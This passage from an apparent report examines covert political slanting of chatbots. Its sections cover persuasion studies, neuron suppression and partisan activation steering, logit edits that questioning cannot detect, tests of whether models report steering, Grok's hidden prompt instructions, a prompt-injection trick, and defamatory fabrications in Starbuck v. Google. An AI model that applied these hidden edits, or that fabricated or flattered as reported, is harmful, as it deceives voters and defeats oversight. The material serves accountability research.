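Experiments on policy issues have found larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about political issues, for nine minutes on average. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. With that combination, 29.7 percent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average.

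However, the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, whether true or false. An operator who wants to persuade people may therefore gain little from using false claims rather than true ones, though one who wants voters to misremember a candidate's record would still need false claims.

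Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended either change, but an update like this can alter a model's political influence without users knowing.

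People are also bad at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Nearly 7,000 people took part, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On ten British policy questions, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If the same is true of answers about candidates, few voters would spot invented evidence in an edited model's answers, and somebody else would have to detect the edit.

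Among participants who took another survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A slanted conversation in spring might therefore have little effect by November, but people who use the same chatbot every week would keep hearing the slant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### When the slant is hidden

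Participants in the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, whereas someone using an edited model asks an ordinary question and expects an honest answer. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a situation closer to the second. They asked 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to discuss political topics with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They added hidden text to each participant's messages to make the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

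In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four public services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. In another task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking the model what the subject was, as they would a search engine, and the biased models still shifted opinions in several comparisons.

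About 54 percent of the people who had talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. The experiment may have been too small to detect partial protection, and it measured only immediate effects. People also had few settled views on the topics, so the results may exaggerate how much a hidden slant could change opinions of a famous candidate. They may be a better guide to a local election in which voters know almost nothing about the candidates.

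Models can also slant their advice without anyone having edited them to do so. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, forced six recent models to choose sides on 220 contested questions, then asked for advice as a user who leaned one way or the other. All six could argue either side equally well when asked to, which is how developers usually test for political even-handedness. But their advice tilted towards the side they had chosen, by amounts that varied greatly between models and topics. When they answered a user's hypothetical question by criticising the user's view, 85 percent of the replies did not mention that the model had its own view. On public policy, three of the six mostly went along with the user, two usually gave no verdict, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, pushed its own side the most.

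This makes a deliberate slant harder to identify, because an outsider who finds a slant cannot assume that it is intentional. Such a slant may also have little effect on voters. Pradhan and colleagues cite other research in which ordinary conversations, with no instruction to persuade, sometimes had no detectable effect.

None of these experiments tested the kind of edit in FOE, in which a model answers a neutral question with one false statement about one candidate. Lin and colleagues studied candidates, but their chatbots openly supported one side with many claims, and the researchers did not randomize whether a given claim was true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues removed topics that named individuals when compiling most of their issues, and Fisher and colleagues used policies and budgets.

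A single false claim would probably persuade people less than a whole persuasive conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. This is only a rough guide, because those claims were arguments about policies, and learning that a candidate opposes something you care about could matter much more. An edited answer would also reach everyone who asked the question, and a shift of a fraction of a point can decide a close race.

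A reversed position could move votes in either direction. If a model reported that Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, some of her supporters might abandon her while some Republicans viewed her more favorably. Researchers could test this by giving voters either the true or the reversed position in answer to the same question, then asking how they intended to vote. They would have to report the results separately for people on each side of the issue, since the average effect could be close to zero even if the false answer had changed many people's voting intentions.

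## The Obama neuron: changes made while a model runs

PoisonGPT and the strongest FOE edits changed a model's weights. An operator can instead leave the weights alone and alter the activations each time the model runs. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for single neurons that an operator could alter in this way to switch off what a model recalls about one person.

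In these models, a neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. It responds to a pattern in the block's input by adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the block's output. The idea for the search comes from the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person. Yona and colleagues tested seven models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on 200 well-known entities, mostly places and films. They class 48 of these as people, though that count includes Thor and Krishna.

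### Finding the neuron

For each entity, the researchers ran the model on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first put the activations on a common scale:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here a is the activation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activations over 399 generic prompts. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

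S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

This time the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and about equally whatever the question. For example, a neuron whose z averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 32. One with the same average but a standard deviation of 8 scores only 8, as does a weaker but steadier one with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

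In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of the entities. For Barack Obama, it was neuron 10941 in layer 2. A neuron can score highest for more than one entity, as one did for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

### Switching recall off and on

To test whether the model relied on the Obama neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by negative numbers down to −3, so that it subtracted what it would normally add. The model still wrote fluently, but its recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale anchored to its answers about unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996.

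Suppression had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities, including 26 of the 48 people. Only about six of those 26 are alive, among them Obama, Trump, Al Gore and Will Smith. Suppressing George W. Bush's neuron did not have such a specific effect.

The researchers also tried the reverse by replacing the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", giving X the average activations of many entities, and then activating one entity's neuron. They report results for 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. With the right neuron activated, the correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases. With another entity's neuron, or with none, it was among them in 1.8 percent. The neuron seems to identify the entity in the question, and later layers then supply the facts.

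Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and Paris also led to a single neuron when written in several scripts. A change attached to the Obama neuron would therefore probably still work when a user mistyped the name. For 190 of the 200 entities, the top neuron stayed the same after Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to make the chat version.

Suppressing a neuron makes a model forget a person, but an operator may want the model to give a particular false answer instead. In a single demonstration, Yona and colleagues changed the model's answer about Obama's spouse by adding a small adjustment to the activations at his name. They computed the adjustment to favour the new answer while preserving six other facts, such as his birthplace and party. But they tested it on the same prompts they had used to compute it, so the demonstration doesn't show how the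 model would answer other questions about the marriage.

The main results also have limits. For the test with X, the researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity and reported the best setting, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. They tested only famous names, and a little-known official may have no such neuron. Other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed the activation test |
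|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

### Steering towards a party

An operator could also make a model say false things about people without targeting anyone in particular. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan "direction" in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning a pattern in the activations that an operator can strengthen or weaken. She trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell Republicans from Democrats, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, meaning it ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time.

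Tam then pushed the model's activations along this direction while it completed 150 sentences on contested issues. When steered to the right, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of "a massive tax increase" and attributed the warning to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. When steered to the left, it wrote that Obama had called an expansion of the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy. Other completions attributed statements to Anthony Fauci. Tam could not trace the specific statements to anything these people had said.

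She gives examples rather than rates, and the steering was imprecise. When she steered the model to the right, it defended changing the number of justices. It still invented a newspaper byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley when she removed the partisan direction. A small model completing political sentences may well fabricate attributions even without steering, and steering may mainly affect whom it misquotes. Someone who steered a model to suit one party's voters could thus cause it to attribute false statements to Obama without intending to change what it says about him.

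### Why a politician's position is harder to change

In the FOE benchmark, by contrast, activation steering mostly failed to reverse a named politician's position. On Mistral, the three steering methods scored between 0.08 and 0.25 out of 2, even lower than on Llama. They also damaged other answers, with the simplest method cutting Llama's score for the same person's other positions from 1.73 to 0.45. With one method, Llama picked the false position 52 percent of the time when choosing between written options, but the method scored only 0.25 when Llama answered freely.

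Cao and colleagues had only one pair of prompts for each direction. One of their methods optimises the adjustment, but it also started from a single pair. Tam had far more data and an easier goal, since any partisan shift counted as a success. The spouse demonstration used an adjustment computed from several prompts, and it changed a name, which needs no supporting evidence.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested steering five models towards a chosen wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The steering worked in 14 to 33 percent of trials, depending on the model. An operator who wanted to misreport a senator's record would probably get better results from a weight edit or a line in the system prompt.

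### The same file, different answers

Steering also appeals to an operator with something to hide, because comparing the model file with a reference copy cannot reveal it. An operator could multiply the Obama neuron's activation by −3 every time the model runs, or edit the file once to multiply by −3 the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output. The arithmetic is the same, so the model would give the same answers either way, but comparing files would reveal only the second change. If operators had to account only for changes to the file, they could avoid this requirement by making the same change at run time.

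Nor can an outsider settle the matter by asking the model more questions. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves this for changes to a model's raw scores, the numbers that the software converts into probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model gives token w the probability P(w) and the operator wants Q(w). The operator can change the raw score z(w) to

z′(w) = z(w) + log(Q(w) / P(w))

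The software exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so the new probability of w is P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which is Q(w). If the model gives the right name 90 percent and a wrong one 10 percent, subtracting about 2.2 from the first score and adding the same amount to the second swaps the two probabilities. This works for any token that the model already gives some probability.

A different model could produce the same probabilities from its weights alone, and nobody could tell the two apart by questioning them. The paper contains no experiments, and the proof doesn't show that an operator could easily compute the right adjustment for every question. Camargo also points out that users can sometimes extract a hidden instruction from a prompt, but these changes, like activation steering, leave no text there to extract.

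An outsider with a trusted copy of the weights could instead rerun the conversation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) replays a provider's output with the same random seed, and more than 98 percent of tokens match when the provider is honest. The method detected a compressed version of a model within 300 tokens. A steered answer should also diverge, but the checker would have to replay a question about the person the steering targets. Attestation, covered later, would instead certify the running software.

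### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

Steering changes a model's activations, so researchers have tested whether the model's answers can reveal the change. "Noticing" steering means only that the model reports a change more often when it is being steered than when it is not.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. For each of 50 words, such as "dust", he took the activations the word produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the word about 20 percent of the time. When he left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual,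 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. This second test is closer to ordinary use, because most users of a steered chatbot would not warn it either.

Open models can also detect injections under the right conditions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B reported injections much more often after researchers removed the internal direction behind its refusals, perhaps because its training had taught it to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model then detected 39.9 percent of injections, up from 0.3 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

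However, some apparent detection is an artefact of steering. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering small models made them more likely to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but just as much more likely to answer "yes" to factual questions whose answer was no. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking three small models which of ten words in the prompt had been altered, if any. The models often found the right word, but they also raised many false alarms.

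Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models were no better than chance at reporting changes made while they ran. A simple classifier reading the activations of two of them detected the changes with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy, so those two models carried information that they didn't report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same for injected "pain" states. Models almost never reported these states beyond the level of the controls, but they could learn to name them.

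Training makes a large difference. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models on 500 injected concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, the models detected 0 to 8 percent of injections.

| Study and model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
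| The same, with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Zou and colleagues: three small models | 44–66% (right word found) | 11–37% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa: Qwen 2.5 32B, trained | 95.5% | 0% |
| The same study: Llama 3 8B, trained | 43.3% | 0% |

The trained models failed to detect some kinds of changes, which an operator could exploit. They detected patterns resembling those in their training, but one model caught only 1 to 9 percent of patterns computed by some other standard methods. Detection also depended on which layer was changed. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma 2 9B on changes made a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported steering on every run, including those without any. Most of the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are in even earlier layers.

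Learning to detect steering also did not protect the models from it. After training, the five models tested on factual questions were easier to steer towards wrong answers, and the success rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models write gibberish, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the planted answer. The training also cut Gemma's score on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, though other models lost less.

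For a politician who suspects steering, the larger problem is that the operator decides whether to train a model this way. Even if the model reported the steering, the operator could filter out the report before any user saw it.

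## Grok's hidden instructions about Elon Musk and Donald Trump

Writing a system prompt requires no technical expertise, unlike steering a model. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the system prompt as a "practical and low-effort" way for a provider to push a model towards an ideology. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also answers questions on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025).

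### How users found the instruction

xAI had released Grok 3 on February 17, with a "Think" setting that displayed the model's reasoning before its answer. According to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025), users turned this setting on, asked "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?", and saw the reasoning refer to an explicit instruction not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch reproduced this once. By the morning of Sunday, February 23, Grok was mentioning Trump again. The instruction therefore affected Grok 3 for less than a week, and perhaps for only a day or two.

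The quoted wording required Grok to leave out certain evidence but did not forbid it to name either man. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title in one answer, according to a Business Insider description quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). An edit like this is harder to spot than a blocked name because the user still gets an answer and cannot see which sources are missing.

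Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change that Sunday. He told users on X that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that Musk was not involved. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI's reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update. xAI is the only source for this account.

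Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should", since xAI had left its prompts open and reversed the change once users objected. He has a point, because a company that hid its prompts better might never have had to explain itself. But xAI's own review had failed, and the prompt also included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this line only kept the prompt from appearing in ordinary answers.

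It also helped that the users who caught the instruction could read Grok's reasoning and were asking about two of the most famous people in the world. A similar instruction about a county prosecutor might have gone unnoticed for months. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, users could no longer see its reasoning, according to the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison (Willison (2026)).

xAI had openly made another change that affected answers about Trump during the same week. Users had shared screenshots in which Grok named Trump or Musk as deserving the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and The Decoder reported that xAI added an instruction to stop Grok from commenting on such cases. Few people would object to that edit, although it used the same method as the one xAI disowned.

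### What xAI's published prompts explained

Grok's answers about the two men had changed again by April 13, when The Decoder reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. Both models now said the question was hard to settle, even when the tester reworded it. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI maintained the prompt had not changed.

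If xAI was right about the prompt, something else had changed. Two models with different weights gave the same cautious answer, so the cause may have been something they shared, such as search, though xAI could also have retrained both. The change may have been unintentional. By April, a search for misinformation on X would have turned up many articles about Grok itself, which could have changed the models' answers.

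xAI began publishing its prompts only after a second incident. On May 14, Grok's bot on X started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Someone had got around the company's review process, xAI admitted in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

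xAI did not reveal who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok gave users a supposed wording of the instruction when they asked, but a chatbot can easily invent one. xAI had already restored the earlier prompt when it promised to publish its prompts, so outsiders still had no authentic copy of the instruction that had caused the trouble.

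In July, the published prompts did reveal a change. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) recounts that Musk had objected to Grok's answer that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, and had promised to fix it. An update then told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users could read this line, and *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported their complaints on July 8.

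Grok then began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that two lines in the published prompt had caused this, the one about the media and one telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later he added that xAI had blamed different text, including a line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The published prompt had therefore led a careful reader to suspect the wrong lines. Willison also relayed an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that a small change to a prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so the way xAI had trained Grok probably mattered too.

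Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning rather than to an instruction. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions but was an xAI product, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to rely on "independent analysis" instead. Outsiders could read the new line but could not check xAI's explanation for the behavior.

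In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk excessively. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Grok rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and "the single greatest person in modern history". Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to trick the model. Engadget noted that many of the questions were simple and that xAI had updated Grok to version 4.1 a few days earlier. Posts containing the praise then began to disappear.

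The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found nothing in the published prompt that clearly accounted for the flattery either. xAI had updated the prompt three days earlier, but the additions included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. Only the version of Grok on X seemed to be affected, since the separate chatbot said that James had a better physique than Musk. If both versions ran on the same weights, a change to the weights is a less likely cause. The version on X also read other users' posts, so a wave of jokes about Musk could have led Grok to flatter him more, which would have prompted more jokes.

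### Grok in 2026

The falsehoods have not always favoured Musk. In August 2026, Grok falsely accused him and called for an assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). According to the headline, Grok blamed a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a post. Grok was vulnerable to this from early on because it searched X for posts. In February 2025, Willison described how Fabian Stelzer posted instructions next to a nonsense word, after which anyone who sent Grok that word received a haiku advertising an AI product. The same trick could attach a lie to a politician's name without any change to xAI's own prompt. However, Grok's explanation of the August incident is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at explaining their own faults.

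Two months later, a research team called Convovo tested how models recommend candidates, working with Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. They asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and demanded a single name. These are the main results, as reported by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向*, an article on a Taiwanese news site:

| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
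|---|---|---|
| Search on: picks among major-party candidates | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Search on: refusals out of 1,437 answers | 313 | 375 |
| Search off, candidates named: races refused all three times | 43 of 479 | 441 of 479 |

Grok's preference depended heavily on search. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), 39 percent of Grok's answers cited a conservative Christian voting guide, 23 percent the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action, and 41 percent posts on X. In a smaller test of 30 races without search, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights, while Grok's comes from its searches and sources.

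These figures come from the API, which programmers use to send questions directly to a model. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.

The researchers also noticed that a query to Grok came with about 1,240 extra tokens, roughly 900 words, that they could neither read nor remove. Begeek raises the possibility of hidden instructions, but the text could also be something more ordinary, such as a description of how to use the search tool. xAI has admitted to adding text of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that xAI's GitHub collection includes the "injected prefix prompts" it puts before programmers' queries. The results don't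 show that xAI told Grok to favour Republicans.

Outsiders could at least have compared the two texts if xAI had kept its published prompts current. In September 2026, the prompts on the GitHub page of xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, were still dated November 18, 2025, while other projects on the page had been updated only days earlier. The last change came in the same week as the flattery episode and long before Grok 4.7. xAI had edited the prompts often in 2025, so it more likely stopped publishing changes than left the prompts untouched for ten months.

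### What a published prompt can prove

Publishing a prompt puts the operator on record, so outsiders can quote the text, compare it with earlier versions and ask why a line appeared. Publishing a false version is risky, because users sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its instructions. If strangers extract the same 900 words in separate conversations, the model probably didn't invent them, and the operator would be embarrassed if they didn't match the published version.

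But nothing guarantees that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and after the July episode Willison recommended that the company publish every new prompt there automatically. That would keep xAI from forgetting to post a prompt, but the company could still post a false one because it would control the automatic system. Cryptographic proof of which prompt is running, covered later, is meant to address this problem.

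A published prompt can be authentic but incomplete. GitHub lists xAI's prompts as Jinja templates, which have blanks that software fills in for each conversation. In 2024, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, according to Willison. A company could publish its real template and still use a blank to insert a sentence about a candidate only for users in that candidate's state.

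Token counts can help reveal hidden instructions. If a company publishes a 300-token prompt but bills programmers for 1,240 tokens beyond their own input, it has added something else. A matching count would be weaker evidence that the published prompt is the one in use, since an operator could swap one line for another of the same length.

A prompt also doesn't reveal changes to training, search or filters. If further training had made Grok more cautious about Musk in April 2025, the prompt could still have been genuine, complete and unchanged. Readers can also wrongly blame a suspicious line in the prompt, as Willison did in his first guess about the July episode. To test whether such a line causes a behaviour, someone would have to run the same model with and without it, but outsiders usually can't remove the operator's prompt.

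### What companies publish and what they let operators hide

Most large developers publish less than xAI did. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their leading models. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts go back to August 2024 and include a record of changes, but they do not cover the API. Willison also found that they omitted the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

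Businesses that build on these models write their own prompts, and the developers' rules let them keep those prompts secret. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, a model may refuse to reveal a confidential instruction but should not deny that it exists or lie about it. A business's explicit instructions can override the default of honesty towards users, within limits set by higher rules. OpenAI also promised to be more open when it uses system prompts to change a model's behaviour significantly in its own consumer products, but this general commitment does not require it to publish the prompts.

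Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, is stricter about falsehoods than about withholding information. A business may give Claude a different name, keep its instructions confidential and tell it not to discuss certain subjects. But the business may not instruct Claude to deny having a system prompt or to give users false information that could deceive them. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't explain why.

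So a company could stop Claude from discussing a lawsuit against its founder, but could not make Claude deny that the lawsuit exists. An instruction like the one in Grok's prompt falls between these cases, because the answer could mislead through its choice of facts even if every statement in it is true. Anthropic's text also counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, so Claude should probably refuse such an instruction. Whether it would do so reliably depends on its training, and a user who never sees the instruction cannot check whether Claude refused it.

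### Disclosure rules in the United States and the European Union

The US government regulates hidden political instructions mainly through its rules for buying AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful. It also bars their developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A secret instruction to ignore criticism of Trump would seem to break the second rule, but the same instruction might be allowed if the vendor disclosed it.

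In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including information about system prompts, but under the order they must avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Vendors need not publish these documents, and the rules do not cover the Grok that voters use on X.

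Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training and testing, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice adds requirements for the most capable models. Under its Measure 7.1, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign must describe how they intend the model to behave, list the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and provide the system prompt. xAI signed this part of the code. However, the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and a company has to update it mainly when its assessment of severe risks no longer holds, so adding a sentence about Musk to the system prompt would be unlikely to require an update.

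The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended to influence how people vote, but not usually a general chatbot that answers questions about candidates. Providers of high-risk systems must automatically log events and document relevant changes over the system's lifetime, which is closer to an edit log. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates, such as machinery.

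Article 15, which has the same new dates, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, including by poisoning the training data or the model. This would cover an outsider who tampered with a voting-advice system, and might cover Stelzer's trick with the nonsense word. It does not restrain the operator, so if xAI's management had approved the February instruction, Article 15 would not have applied to it even if Grok had counted as high-risk. A separate ban on manipulative techniques, in force since February 2025, does apply to operators, but only if the technique distorts people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

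## Starbuck v. Google: defamation and a claim of deliberate bias

Users discovered Grok's instruction because they could read the model's reasoning. Someone who suspects a less open chatbot can sue its operator, and if the case gets far enough, the court can order the company to hand over internal records. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), filed in Delaware on October 22, alleges that Google's models falsely called him a child rapist, a convicted criminal and a shooter. It also alleges that Google engineered them to damage him, and his source for this is Google's chatbot, Gemini.

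On July 24, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck has not proved any of his allegations. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether he could win if they were. Adams wrote that she was not endorsing Starbuck's claims. A Yam News roundup of AI defamation disputes listed the case as still pending on November 15, 2026.

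### What Starbuck alleges

In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles, videos and books that did not exist. Bard had also written arguments for executing him. He complained on X the same day, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee who had tested Bard asked him for details, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent Google letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

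Starbuck is suing over 22 later statements, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Bloomberg's report of the ruling carried in Claims Journal, says the claims concern Bard, but Adams treats the Bard episode as background.) Fifteen of the 22 date from one week in August, and all the output he describes from that week came from Gemma, the open model that also generated a false accusation against Senator Blackburn. When someone asked Gemma how many victims Starbuck had, its answer was that at least eight women had come forward. Other answers accused him of raping minors and put him near the Capitol during the January 6, 2021, riot, when he was in Tennessee. Gemini later attributed an assault conviction to him, and in October Google's AI described him shooting a man in the leg over a parking space.

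The details kept changing. Gemma named two accusers in reply to one question and a third in reply to another, and Starbuck says that none of them exists. When questioned further, it withdrew the claim of sexual abuse but added that the same women had accused him of mistreating them at work. As with the shifting answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, the changes suggest hallucination, but they don't rule out a deliberate edit, which could link Starbuck's name to sexual misconduct in general and leave the model to make up a new story each time.

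The claim of deliberate bias rests mainly on Gemini's output from September 2025. On September 9, in reply to a prompt that the complaint does not quote, Gemini wrote that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck because of "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. It also wrote that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him, and later wrote that Google wanted to silence a critic.

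Starbuck has one piece of evidence for political bias that does not depend on a chatbot's description of itself. When asked to argue that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death for offending people, Bard refused and called the request harmful. But this compares only two people, in a model that Google has since replaced, and the two conversations may have differed. By Starbuck's account, Bard based its argument against him on the false biography it had already generated.

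### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

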